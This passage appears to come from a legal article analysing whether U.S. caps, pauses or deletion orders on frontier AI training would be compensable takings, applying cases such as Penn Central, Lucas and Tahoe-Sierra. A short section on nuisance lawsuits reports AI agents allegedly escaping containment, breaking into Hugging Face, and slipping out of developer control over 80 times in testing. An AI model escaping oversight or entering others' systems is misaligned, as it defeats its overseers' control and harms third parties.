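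The benefits would also be uneven. A company with a popular model on sale would be protected from newer models, especially if it could keep selling its own, as the Sanders–Casar bill apparently allows. A start-up that had bought chips but not finished a model would have nothing to protect. The government could cite a footnote in *Keystone*, where the U.S. Supreme Court said that courts need not calculate whether each owner gets back as much as it gives up, just as taxpayers are not entitled to a dollar of benefits for every dollar they pay. That argument fits modest burdens spread across a community better than a $9 billion loss at one company.

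Foreign competition weakens the argument further. An American ban would not stop a company like DeepSeek from training in China, and that company would then be like the developer that trains alone. Congress could protect sales at home by forbidding Americans to use its new models, but American companies would still lose customers abroad. The safety benefit would shrink too, because a dangerous system trained overseas could harm people in the United States. In *Plymouth Coal*, the barrier between two mines was made up of a pillar left on each side. If only one company had been required to leave its pillar, it would have given up the same amount of coal for a thinner barrier. An international agreement that bound foreign developers would restore much of the reciprocity if governments could verify compliance.

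The absence of reciprocity would not by itself prove a taking. Brandeis thought reciprocity irrelevant to laws against dangerous uses, and the *Keystone* majority took a broad view of it, reasoning that everyone benefits from living where other people's property is regulated. But a lack of reciprocity would give developers a way to introduce evidence about foreign competition. *Lingle* rules out the argument that a ban is a taking because it will fail. A developer can still argue about who bears the burden, claiming that because training will continue abroad, it gets no protection from rivals to offset what it loses under the ban.

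## The Penn Central test applied to a developer with idle chips

A cap on training runs would leave most chips free for inference, so a typical developer's claim would depend on the Penn Central test. Judges weigh economic impact, investment-backed expectations and the character of the government's action, with no formula for combining them.

### The tower above Grand Central Terminal

The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City*. In 1968, the city's landmarks commission rejected a design for a 55-story office tower above Grand Central Terminal, calling a tower that size over the ornate facade "an aesthetic joke". The railroad company Penn Central, which owned the terminal, claimed that the city had taken its right to build in the air above.

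Penn Central lost six to three. Justice Brennan admitted that the Court had never found a "set formula" for deciding when the public must share an owner's loss, and he drew the three factors from earlier cases. The company had conceded that the station could earn a reasonable return without the tower, and the city let it transfer its unused building rights to at least eight nearby lots. It could also keep running a station with offices and shops, as the site's owners had for 65 years, and Brennan called this use the company's primary expectation. The city had not occupied or used the airspace.

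The government would compare a developer's next training run to Penn Central's proposed tower, because each is a profitable project that the owner has not begun. The developer could answer that it used its chips mainly for large runs, so a cap would end an existing use and defeat its primary expectation. Brennan treated the difference between existing and planned uses as relevant, but he drew it by contrasting the terminal with Hadacheck's brickyard and the *Goldblatt* gravel pit, where the government had stopped existing uses and still owed nothing.

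### Measuring the loss

Courts measure economic impact by comparing what the property is worth with the rule and without it:

loss = 1 − (value after ÷ value before)

Suppose Congress permanently caps training runs at 10^25 operations. Two developers each own a cluster (networked chips and the building that houses them) that would have sold for $10 billion without the cap.

**The general cluster** is near a large city and has good connections to customers. Its owner can switch it to inference or sell it to someone who will. Its value has fallen from $10 billion to $7 billion, a loss of 30 percent.

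**The specialized site** is remote, and its owner paid heavily for a network that only very large runs need. The site is now worth $1.5 billion, mostly for its chips, which a buyer would have to move. The loss in value is 1 − (1.5 ÷ 10), or 85 percent.

The "before" value is a market price, which may be well below what the developer paid. Chips lose value quickly even without a ban. Many cloud companies cut their rental prices for Nvidia's H100 by more than half between 2023 and 2025. If a developer paid $14 billion for a cluster that was worth $10 billion just before the ban, the ban did not cause that $4 billion loss.

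The "after" value is harder to estimate because a ban would push many clusters into inference at once. Inference prices could fall, and the general cluster might then be worth much less than $7 billion. But much computing already goes to work that a cap would allow. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with around $2 billion going to inference and most of the rest to experiments and other research rather than the final training runs of released models. Many of those experiments would use fewer than 10^25 operations.

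A case about a mobile home park suggests that a court would not count a developer's debts when measuring its loss from a ban. The owner bought the park in Carson, California, for about $23 million in 2006, borrowing $18 million, and the yearly loan payments exceeded the previous owner's profit. The city then approved much smaller rent increases than the owner wanted. A jury found a taking and awarded more than $3 million, but the Ninth Circuit reversed in *Colony Cove Properties v. City of Carson* (2018). Judge Hurwitz explained that two identical parks cannot differ in value merely because their owners financed them differently. The owner had shown lost income but not what the park was worth after the city's decisions. Even the owner's own figure of $5.7 million in lost rent was only 24.8 percent of the purchase price.

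A developer that had borrowed $8 billion to build the general cluster would owe more than the cluster was now worth. The ban might bankrupt it, but on that reasoning its loss for takings purposes would still be 30 percent.

Suppose each developer had also spent $500 million on a training run that the ban stopped partway, leaving the checkpoints worthless. If the run was worth what it cost, the general cluster's loss rises only from 30 to 33 percent and the specialized site's from 85 to 86 percent. But a run's value can differ widely from its cost. If buyers would have valued the half-finished model at $3 billion, the general cluster's loss would rise to 46 percent, because the combined value of cluster and model would fall from $13 billion to $7 billion. After *Andrus*, courts would want convincing evidence of that price.

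### Chip, run, cluster or company

These percentages depend on what a court counts as the whole property, which lawyers call the denominator. Suppose each cluster was originally worth $10 billion, with $6 billion in chips and $4 billion in land, building and network. After the ban, the general cluster's chips are worth $4.8 billion and the rest $2.2 billion. The specialized cluster's chips are worth $1.2 billion and the rest $0.3 billion. Each developer belongs to a company that was worth $200 billion in total and lost nothing else.

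| Property counted | Loss, general cluster | Loss, specialized site |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished run alone | 100% | 100% |
| Chips alone | 20% | 80% |
| Land, building and network alone | 45% | 92.5% |
| Whole cluster | 30% | 85% |
| Cluster and run together | 33% | 86% |
| Whole company | 1.75% | 4.5% |

A developer probably cannot measure its loss against only the use that the ban forbids. In *Penn Central*, Justice Brennan refused to consider the air above the station separately and measured the loss against the whole city block.

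The leading case on choosing among the others is the Supreme Court's *Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017). Four siblings owned two adjoining lots on the St. Croix River, which their parents had bought separately in the 1960s. They wanted to sell the empty one, Lot E, to pay for moving the cabin on the other. State and local rules forbade the sale because neither lot had an acre of buildable land and one family now owned both. An appraiser valued the pair at $698,300 under the rules and $771,000 as two separate building lots, a loss of about 9 percent. For Lot E alone, the loss was roughly 90 percent, if one combines that appraiser's figures with the family's own appraisal of $40,000 for the lot as unbuildable land.

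Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for five justices that the two lots were one property. He said judges should ask whether an owner would reasonably expect the law to treat the holdings together. They should consider how state and local law divides the land, the land's physical features, and whether the restricted part adds value to the rest. The siblings' lots touched along their longest edge and were worth far more together than they would have been as separate regulated lots.

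Chief Justice John Roberts dissented, though he did not object to the family losing. He would have defined the property by its state-law boundaries and considered the neighboring lot only when deciding whether the regulation went too far. He objected that Kennedy's approach counts the government's reasons for a regulation in its favor twice, once in defining the property and again in judging the burden. Three of the five justices in the majority have since left the Court, so Roberts's view may have better prospects now.

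Chips have no lot lines, but under Kennedy's considerations the relevant unit of property is fairly clearly the cluster. Its owner bought the chips to work together, wired them into one machine and housed them in one building. The whole company is a less natural unit. Kennedy wrote that separate holdings may be harder to combine when they do not add to each other's value. New York's highest court had suggested in the Grand Central case that income from the railroad's nearby hotels and offices should count toward the return on the station, but Justice Scalia later called that kind of calculation "unsupportable" in *Lucas*. The government would have a better argument for combining several sites if a company moved its computing jobs freely among them, because an owner who runs them as one system might expect the law to treat them as one property.

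Roberts's approach would help most where the loss falls on land and buildings. At the specialized site, the land and buildings lost 92.5 percent of their value, while the movable chips lost 80 percent. Corporate structure may also matter. In 2025, Meta put a large Louisiana data center into a joint venture owned mostly by funds that the investment firm Blue Owl manages. Such a venture has few other assets, so a loss on the data center would be a larger share of its total value. Courts would be suspicious of a company that moved a cluster into a new subsidiary just before a ban, since Kennedy warned about owners who redraw property lines because they expect a rule.

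### Losses that courts have and have not compensated

In *Penn Central*, Brennan cited *Euclid* and *Hadacheck*, where owners had lost 75 percent and, by his figure, 87.5 percent of their property's value without compensation. In *Colony Cove*, Hurwitz noted that losses between 75 and 92.5 percent had not amounted to takings and, like the Federal Circuit, knew of no court that had found a taking where the loss was below 50 percent. According to a Willamette University summary (2013), the Ninth Circuit had also rejected a claim by a park owner who alleged a 75 percent fall in income, partly because the rent rule was already in place when the owner bought the park.

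Owners have nevertheless won with losses in the same range. Houghton, Lund and Stormes (2023), in *Application of The Penn Central Test*, report that New York courts found a taking when the loss was 82 percent but not when it was 64 percent. In *Florida Rock Industries v. United States* (1999), the Court of Federal Claims found a taking for a 73.1 percent loss after the government refused a permit to mine limestone under a wetland. In *Yancey v. United States* (1990), the Federal Circuit upheld an award for a 77 percent loss after a bird flu quarantine led a couple to sell healthy breeding turkeys for slaughter. The last two cases matter more than their number might suggest because large takings claims against the United States go to these two courts.

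The general cluster's 30 percent loss is well below any loss that courts are known to have compensated. The specialized site's 85 percent loss is large enough to support a serious claim, but owners with similar losses have both won and lost, so the claim would depend on the other two Penn Central factors.

### What developers had reason to expect

An owner's expectation counts only if a reasonable investor would have held it when buying the property, so the date of investment matters.

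Developers have had some warning since early 2023. That March, thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Elon Musk signed it the same month he incorporated xAI, so xAI would have difficulty arguing that nobody had thought of a pause. In May, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested to a Senate committee that a new agency license the most capable models. In October, President Biden issued *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an order that required reports on large runs and opened by describing both AI's promise and its risks to national security.

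Legislatures then began to regulate large models. The European Union's extra duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations began to apply in August 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. All three laws are based on the assumption that large runs will continue. They gave developers reason to expect paperwork, inspections and perhaps licensing, which are less restrictive than a ban.

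In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit considered Massachusetts's plan to publish the ingredients of cigarettes. As Marien recounts, the court acknowledged that tobacco was heavily regulated but still found that companies could reasonably expect their ingredient lists to stay secret. By analogy, a developer could have expected regulation in general without expecting a ban on large training runs.

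The government would respond by citing developers' own promises to stop. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Anthropic's 2023 commitment to "pause the scaling" of new models if they outpaced its safeguards, along with later pledges by OpenAI and Meta to halt development in similar circumstances. Investors who read these statements knew that clusters might sit idle for safety reasons. But each company kept the decision about when to stop for itself, and a promise to pause on its own terms isn't consent to a permanent cap set by Congress.

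Developers would answer that the federal government encouraged them to build. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026. That order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), credits his administration with unleashing investment in AI and refuses to stifle it with "overly burdensome regulation".

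That order gives developers less than it seems to. Its section on frontier models provides only that it does not *authorize* a licensing requirement. Congress remains free to create one, although news reports describe the order as ruling out mandatory licensing. A closing provision adds that the order creates no right enforceable against the United States. A month later, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said that lawmakers might consider mandatory testing before release. It also noted that this same administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. A careful investor would have noticed that even an administration friendly to developers was willing to intervene.

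The precedents on government encouragement also favor the government. Monsanto won protection only for the years when a statute expressly guaranteed secrecy, and no statute guarantees anyone the right to train large models. In *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States* (1988), the Federal Circuit rejected a claim over a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. According to Marien, the government had induced the company to build it, and private investors had spent more than $200 million before later administrations stopped the project.

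*State courts struggle to apply Penn Central test to regulatory takings* (Blevins, 2025) surveyed state cases and found that judges often consider stricter rules foreseeable but treat hopes of looser ones as speculation. A court that did the same would hold the 2023 warnings against a developer and give it little credit for the 2025 revocation. This seems unfair to companies that took a president at his word, but it is hard to see how one president's support could oblige a later Congress to pay.

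Since chips become outdated within several years, a developer challenging a ban passed in 2027 would have bought nearly all the equipment in its claim after the first warnings, and much of it during the period of encouragement. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $52 billion on capital projects in 2024 and $91 billion in 2025, and in February 2026 it forecast $175 billion to $185 billion for the year. The developer with the strongest claim is probably one that committed its money between January 2025 and September 2026, after the revocation and before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill.

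A developer who bought chips after September 2026 has a weaker claim, but a court should hesitate to treat a pending bill as notice. Most bills fail, and if a pending bill counted as notice, any member of Congress could weaken property rights by introducing one. Even buying after a law takes effect does not automatically defeat a claim, as Kennedy pointed out in *Murr*, although a reasonable restriction already in place does affect what a buyer can fairly expect.

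### A safety rule for everyone or a burden on a few

In *Penn Central*, Brennan explained the character factor mainly by contrasting a physical invasion, which supports the owner's claim, with a public program that adjusts "the benefits and burdens of economic life", which favors the government. A compute cap is closer to the second. Judges also consider whether the rule protects health or safety. The Federal Circuit gave that purpose considerable weight in *Rose Acre Farms v. United States* (2009), where an egg producer lost a claim over restrictions meant to control salmonella. Evidence that large training runs are dangerous would therefore help the government.

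Judges may also ask whether the rule burdens only a few owners. Penn Central argued that the landmarks law picked out individual buildings, whereas zoning applies to a whole district. Brennan answered that the city had designated over 400 landmarks and 31 historic districts under one comprehensive plan, and that laws commonly burden some owners more than others. Justice Rehnquist, in dissent, thought that choosing 400 buildings out of more than a million looked very much like singling out.

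A cap of 10^25 operations applies on its face to anyone, and Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above that level by mid-2025. If Congress instead set the threshold so high that it caught only three companies, or named them in the statute, developers could make much better use of Rehnquist's complaint about singling out a few owners. That would be their most promising argument about the character of the government's action. Blevins found that courts were more likely to have decided the case on character when the owner won than when the owner lost, and in several of those wins the court stressed the disproportionate burden on the claimant. No owner in the survey won where the court relied on economic impact alone.

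The 2024 law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban is a useful comparison because its text names both ByteDance and TikTok. In *TakeTok*, Marien assumed that a ban would destroy all of the app's value in the United States and argued that it would still not be a taking. The argument leaves out the character of the government action. In a footnote, Marien calls that factor "entirely undefined" and sees nothing distinctive in the form of the law.

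Marien instead considers the reasons for the ban under the expectations factor. A judge would ask whether the government's goal has historical precedent and whether this business should have expected this method. In TikTok's case, the goal is national security, and the government has a long record of banning imports. When an owner had weak expectations but suffered a total loss, Marien would give more weight to the expectations, since otherwise the government would have to compensate drug dealers whenever it banned a new drug.

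Marien's first question is easy for the government to answer about a training cap, since legislatures have restricted dangerous activities for centuries. The second is harder. ByteDance had reason to expect restrictions as a foreign company in a country that often restricts foreign trade, but an American developer training models at home has no comparable history to go on. Marien anticipates this problem and cautions courts against demanding close historical parallels when an industry is young. That caution is sensible, but taken far enough it would mean that the owner of any new technology must expect any new ban, so the expectations factor would protect nobody in a new field.

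Leaving out the character factor is also least convincing for the law Marien discusses, because that law named TikTok. TikTok's lawsuit did not resolve the point. The D.C. Circuit rejected the takings claim in December 2024, largely because the company could still sell the business and so had not lost all its value.

### How often owners win

Property-rights advocates complain that the test is a formality before the government wins. Blevins, who works for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which represents property owners, counted 28 victories for owners in 235 state cases, or 11.9 percent. In the federal appeals courts, the student author Ramsey Thrasher counted 24 in 366, or 6.6 percent, according to Inverse Condemnation's *Daunting*. Owners who claim a total loss do worse still, winning 1.6 percent of more than 1,700 cases, according to Brown and Merriam's *On the Twenty-Fifth Anniversary of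 Lucas* (2023). Justice Clarence Thomas has called Penn Central a "standardless standard", and an opinion column, the Washington Examiner's *The government took your property without buying it* (2026), describes it as a tax on litigation. The column overstates the problem when it says that an owner whose land falls in value from $2 million to $400,000 has no constitutional remedy. An owner with an 80 percent loss can still sue under Penn Central, as the winners in New York and in *Yancey* did.

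Low success rates alone do not show that courts are biased, because governments may settle strong claims or grant exemptions before a judge rules, leaving judges to decide the weaker ones. The cases also mostly concern land, and nobody knows whether judges would be more or less sympathetic to a company with $10 billion of chips. A developer's lawyer would still have to start from these success rates.

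### The likely result for each site

The owner of the general cluster would very probably lose. The cluster keeps 70 percent of its value, the unfinished run hardly changes that figure, and the chips still earn money. The owner's best argument is fairness, under *Armstrong*, since it would lose $3 billion for the public's benefit soon after the government had urged it to invest. That might persuade a court that cared more about who bears the loss than about the percentage lost, but the court would have to find a taking for a loss of less than 50 percent, and the Federal Circuit knew of no successful claim below that level.

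The specialized site is a much closer case. If Congress passed a general cap backed by solid evidence of danger, the government would be somewhat more likely to win, because the developer invested after years of warnings and courts have left larger losses uncompensated. The developer would have a better chance if it had built during the period of federal encouragement and the law burdened only a few companies.

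The developer's best precedent is *Yancey*, in which the owners of healthy turkeys recovered for a 77 percent loss even though the quarantine was a reasonable health measure. A company could claim to be in the same position if it trained only harmless models at the specialized site, but not if it trained the kind of agents that broke into Hugging Face. The government would then argue that the company's own models posed the danger the ban was meant to prevent.

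## Models and machines left with no lawful use, and orders to destroy them

An owner can sometimes avoid the Penn Central test by showing that a law left the property with no economic use or that the government physically took it. A cap on training runs would rarely do either, because owners could still use their chips for inference. A ban on possessing a model could leave it with no lawful use, and an order to erase it would destroy the property itself.

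### Two lots on the Isle of Palms

In 1986, David Lucas, a contractor, paid $975,000 for two vacant lots on a barrier island near Charleston, South Carolina. He planned to build houses like the ones next door, and he then needed no permit from the state's coastal agency. Two years later, the state redrew its protected zone and banned habitable buildings on both lots. He could still build a small deck or a narrow walkway.

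In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), Lucas argued that the state had to pay him because a law against building on his lots had made them worthless. He did not dispute that the law was valid or that building harmed the beach. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a rule denying all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, however important its purpose, unless background principles of property or nuisance law already barred the use.

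Justice Scalia gave several reasons for the rule. To the owner, losing every use of land is much like losing the land itself. Such cases are rare, so paying for them would not keep the government from functioning. And a state that makes an owner leave land in its natural condition may be getting a park for free. This last reason fits AI poorly, because idle chips give the public nothing similar to a park.

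The finding that the lots were worthless was doubtful. Justice Kennedy called it "curious", and Justice Blackmun noted in dissent that the sea had covered the property from 1957 to 1963. But the state had not challenged the finding in time, so the Court accepted it. South Carolina's highest court then found no background principle that barred the houses. The state bought the lots and later resold them for building.

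### Chips that can still do other work

The total-loss rule in *Lucas* would not help most owners of chips. The general cluster in the earlier example kept 70 percent of its value after a training cap, and even the specialized site kept 15 percent. In *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), an owner claimed that his land had fallen in value from $3.15 million to $200,000, a loss of about 94 percent. The Supreme Court refused to apply the rule because he could still build a house on part of the land. Scalia acknowledged in a footnote to *Lucas* that an owner who loses 95 percent might not qualify for the automatic rule but could still sue under *Penn Central*.

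A small resale price does not always defeat a total-loss claim. In *Lost Tree Village v. United States* (2015), the government denied a permit to fill a Florida wetland, cutting the land's value from about $4.2 million to $27,500. The Federal Circuit still found a total loss, reasoning that being able to sell land nobody can use is not itself an economic use. The owner of a site with a similarly small scrap value could cite this decision if Congress banned all AI computing there, but not if it banned only large training runs.

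### A model that nobody may keep

A ban on possession, like the precursor provision in the Sanders–Casar bill, could reduce a model's lawful value to zero. The developer could not sell the model abroad either, unless Congress allowed the export of models it considered too dangerous to possess in the United States.

The developer's main difficulty would be that weights are personal property rather than land. In *Lucas*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that because states have traditionally had a high degree of control over commerce, an owner of personal property should expect that a new rule might make it "economically worthless". Justice Scalia's majority opinion cited the eagle feathers in *Andrus* as an example.

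Scalia qualified the remark in parentheses, saying it applied at least when the property's only productive use is sale or manufacture for sale. A developer could argue that its model has another productive use. OpenAI and Anthropic do not normally sell the weights of their best models. They charge customers for the answers, much as a factory owner keeps the machines and sells what they make. The argument is reasonable, but "at least" leaves courts free to apply the remark more widely.

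Lower courts disagree on whether the total-loss rule applies to property other than land. When the First Circuit struck down Massachusetts's disclosure law for cigarette ingredients in *Philip Morris*, one judge in the majority thought that publishing a trade secret destroys it completely and is therefore a per se taking. The other thought the total-loss rule should apply only to land and found a taking under *Penn Central* instead, as Musser recounts. In a later case about gun accessories, the Fourth Circuit limited the rule to land.

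*Armstrong* gives developers some support. A shipbuilder defaulted on a contract for Navy boats, and the government took the unfinished hulls. Unpaid suppliers held liens (enforceable claims) on the materials, and the transfer made those liens worthless. *Per Se Non-Takings* explains that the Court accepted this as a taking. A lien on a boat is not land, so the complete loss of other kinds of property can also require payment. But the government got the boats in *Armstrong*, and it would get nothing from a model that a developer had to delete.

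Whether the loss is total also depends on what counts as the property, known as the denominator. The loss is total if the property is the one model, but only partial if it is everything the developer made in the same research program, including smaller models that remain legal. A flagship model with its own name, customers and security controls looks like a separate asset, unlike a half-trained checkpoint from a series of similar experiments.

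### A pause with no end date

A pause could temporarily leave an unreleased model with no lawful commercial use. Under the Sanders–Casar pause, its developer could neither deploy nor modify it. The main precedent on temporary bans is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002).

Lake Tahoe, on the border between California and Nevada, was losing its clarity because rain washed nutrients off roads and roofs into the water. The two states told a regional agency to write a new development plan. While writing it, the agency stopped construction on the most sensitive land for two years and then for another eight months. About 400 owners of vacant lots sued, arguing that *Lucas* required payment for any period, however short, in which they could make no economic use of their land.

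The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim by six votes to three. Justice Stevens wrote that a 32-month ban affects only part of a parcel's life, just as a setback rule affects only part of its area. Land recovers its value when the ban ends, so a temporary ban cannot make it worthless. A court should therefore consider the length of the delay along with other circumstances. Stevens suggested that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special skepticism, but he declined to make one year the limit.

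The owners had made their case harder by giving up any argument under Penn Central. They had also challenged the mere enactment of the bans without offering evidence about particular lots. The trial court had found that people at Tahoe waited an average of 25 years between buying a lot and building a house. Compare that with a chip that its owner expects to use for five years:

32 months ÷ 300 months ≈ 11 percent of the usual wait at Tahoe

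32 months ÷ 60 months ≈ 53 percent of the chip's working life

A chip does not recover its value when a pause ends, because newer chips have come out in the meantime. Stevens's reason for treating temporary bans leniently is therefore much weaker for hardware. But owners could still use their chips to serve customers during the pause, so they would still need to prove a taking under Penn Central.

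Weights, by contrast, become outdated mainly because competitors release better models, and a pause would stop American competitors from doing so. An unreleased model might keep much of its value through a short pause, but it might be worth very little if Chinese developers passed it before the pause ended.

The Tahoe agency missed its deadlines, but the trial court found that it had acted in good faith. The Sanders–Casar pause would instead last until a new department had its staff and rules. A developer could point out that the ban in *Lucas* had no end date either and was in force for only two years before the state amended it. Chief Justice Rehnquist made a similar point in his *Tahoe-Sierra* dissent, warning that governments could avoid paying by labeling a ban temporary. A court would probably treat the pause as temporary at first, because Congress had tied it to a definite task. That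 treatment would become harder to justify if Congress left the department unfunded for years.

### Could a court already stop a large training run?

Even a developer with a total loss would get no compensation if the ban only stopped what nuisance law already prohibited. No court had applied nuisance law to a training run before 2026, but two lawsuits filed in San Francisco in November could lead a court to do so.

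California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its models while training and experimenting with them. It also alleges that OpenAI missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about safety and letting its agents enter other people's systems. It also claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which in California means a nuisance that affects a community or a considerable number of people.

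The state wants injunctions, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct and penalties of $2,500 per violation. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that no court had ruled on the claims as of November 17. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. That reply may help OpenAI against Bonta, but in a later takings case the government could use it to argue that the danger comes with the activity and is not one company's mistake.

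A victory for California would support only part of a training ban. The state argues that the possible harm outweighs the social value of *unsafe* testing, and in its complaint it praises AI's potential benefits to medicine and the economy. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the suit would force OpenAI to monitor its models and test them in secure environments. A court could order both without stopping OpenAI from training larger models.

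Bonta's account of the cause could help developers. He dismissed talk of rogue AI and blamed the attack on a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If careless containment was the problem, a developer with good containment could argue that nuisance law never prohibited its runs.

The other suit seeks something much closer to a ban. On November 12, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that the plaintiffs want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model. This suit also relies on the Unfair Competition Law. The plaintiffs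 say the companies violate California's policies of promoting safe frontier AI, preventing public nuisances and protecting computers from intruders. They also cite a state law that bars developers from arguing in their defense that an AI acted on its own.

The suit asks for limits on future development, so existing chatbots would stay available for now, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. If the nonprofits won on a nuisance theory and an appeals court affirmed, the federal government would have a precedent that building a more powerful model can itself be unlawful. A win based only on unfair competition law would be less useful to the government because that law is a statute, and the Supreme Court said in *Palazzolo* that a statute does not become a background principle merely because a legislature passed it.

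Courts are usually reluctant to stop an activity before it has caused harm, and a judge may prefer to order better isolation. But California's courts have read public nuisance broadly. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a state appeals court held paint companies responsible for having promoted, decades earlier, lead paint for use inside homes. Oklahoma's highest court read nuisance law more narrowly in 2021, refusing to apply it to a company's marketing of opioids.

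That variation matters because background principles come mainly from the law of the state where the property is located. Many large training sites are outside California, including xAI's in Tennessee and Meta's in Louisiana. A California decision might persuade judges elsewhere, but it would not determine what the owner of a Tennessee data center may do. A ruling by the trial court in San Francisco would not even bind other California courts.

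Florida sued OpenAI in June and asked the court to end what the complaint calls "a dangerous public nuisance". In September, the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight more states sued in October, partly to stop OpenAI from building self-improving models unless it can align them with human values.

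The Court also said in *Lucas* that if similar owners may continue a banned use, that use was probably lawful all along. If Congress exempted government laboratories from a ban, or let companies keep models they had already released, the government would find it harder to argue that nuisance law had always prohibited the uses that remained banned.

### Raisins and union organizers

A developer would have a much better case if the government took physical control of its property. In *Horne*, federal rules made raisin growers set aside part of their crop for the government without payment, 47 percent in one year and 30 percent in the next. The government could sell these raisins or give them away to keep prices up, and growers had a right to any profit left over, which was often nothing. The Horne family refused to hand over their raisins, and the government fined them about $480,000 for the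 raisins' value, plus a penalty of more than $200,000.

Eight of the nine justices found a per se taking. Chief Justice Roberts acknowledged that Scalia had told owners of personal property to expect severe regulation, but wrote that people still do not expect the government to take their belongings. He added that a limit on production might cost a grower as much as a seizure without being a per se taking, because the means the government uses matter under the Constitution. A training cap resembles a limit on production.

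*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) extended the rule on physical takings to temporary access. California let union organizers enter farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The Court held 6–3 that this was a per se taking of the farms' right to keep people out. Roberts wrote that the main question is whether the government has taken property for itself or someone else, or has only restricted what the owner may do with it.

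Under these decisions, orders that cost a developer the same amount could lead to very different results:

| Order | Who has the property afterward | Where a court would probably start |
|---|---|---|
| Do not train above the cap | The owner | Penn Central |
| Keep chips switched off | The owner | Penn Central, or the total-loss rule if the order is permanent |
| Move chips to a government warehouse | The government | Per se physical taking |
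| Delete the weights | Nobody | Disputed |
| Forfeit chips after a violation | The government | Usually no taking |
| Transfer shares to a public fund | The government | Per se taking, unless it is a tax |

Compulsory storage is a realistic possibility. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, drafted an international agreement in 2025 that would concentrate large numbers of AI chips in monitored facilities. If federal officers took custody of the chips, even for six months, the developer could claim a per se taking. If the chips instead sat completely idle for six months in the owner's own locked building, a court would probably apply Penn Central. This distinction is firmly part of current law, though it may seem artificial to an owner who suffers the same loss either way.

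Monitoring equipment raises a smaller version of the same problem. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Court held that New York had taken property by making a landlord accept a cable company's boxes and wires, although they used very little space. It said the question would be different if the landlord had to install and own the equipment, as with a smoke detector. Congress could therefore reduce the risk of a taking by making developers buy their own meters and cameras.

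Ordinary inspections should not require the government to pay compensation. In *Cedar Point*, Roberts said that the government may make access a condition of a license if the access is related and proportionate to the risks of the licensed activity. Visits to check the size of training runs would fit that exception fairly easily. Copying a developer's weights during a visit would be much harder to defend.

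### Bans on gun accessories

The closest cases to an order to delete a banned model involve bump stocks, which let a semiautomatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. After a gunman used them to kill dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, Maryland banned them along with similar devices. Owners who kept them could face three years in prison. The law exempted owners who got federal authorization, but the federal firearms bureau announced that it had no power to process applications.

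A gun rights group and four individuals sued and lost 2–1 in the Fourth Circuit. Judge Thacker (2020) wrote for the majority in *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* that the Supreme Court had recognized only two kinds of per se regulatory taking. The first is the occupation of property by strangers, as in *Loretto*, and Maryland had not let anyone take possession of the devices. The second is a total loss, as in *Lucas*, which Thacker limited to land. Judge Julius Richardson dissented, reasoning that a law forcing owners to give up possession is a physical taking even if the government does not keep the property.

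Maryland Shall Issue, which lost the case, objected in *Court Uphold's MD's Taking of Rapid Fire Trigger Activators* that a state could now ban any personal property without paying, as long as it kept nothing for itself. In its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2020), the group asked the Supreme Court to decide whether *Horne* protects lawfully bought property from a total ban. Maryland replied in its *Brief in Opposition* (2021) that *Horne* created no such rule, and that a state using its police power for public safety owes no compensation. The Court declined to hear the case, so it did not rule on either argument.

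If *Hogan* applied to AI, an order to delete a model would not be a per se taking, because nobody else would receive the weights. Oddly, a developer would then have a strong claim if officials put its model in a vault, where it would still exist, but a weak one if they made the developer erase it. The best defense of the majority's approach is that the government is tempted to seize things it can use but has little reason to destroy things without cause. That justifies scrutinizing seizures more closely, but it doesn't explain why an owner who loses everything to a destruction order should have a weaker claim.

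*Hogan* does not rule out a claim under *Penn Central*, which the Fourth Circuit did not consider because the owners argued only for a per se taking. A developer should plead both theories. The Federal Circuit is also free to disagree with the Fourth Circuit.

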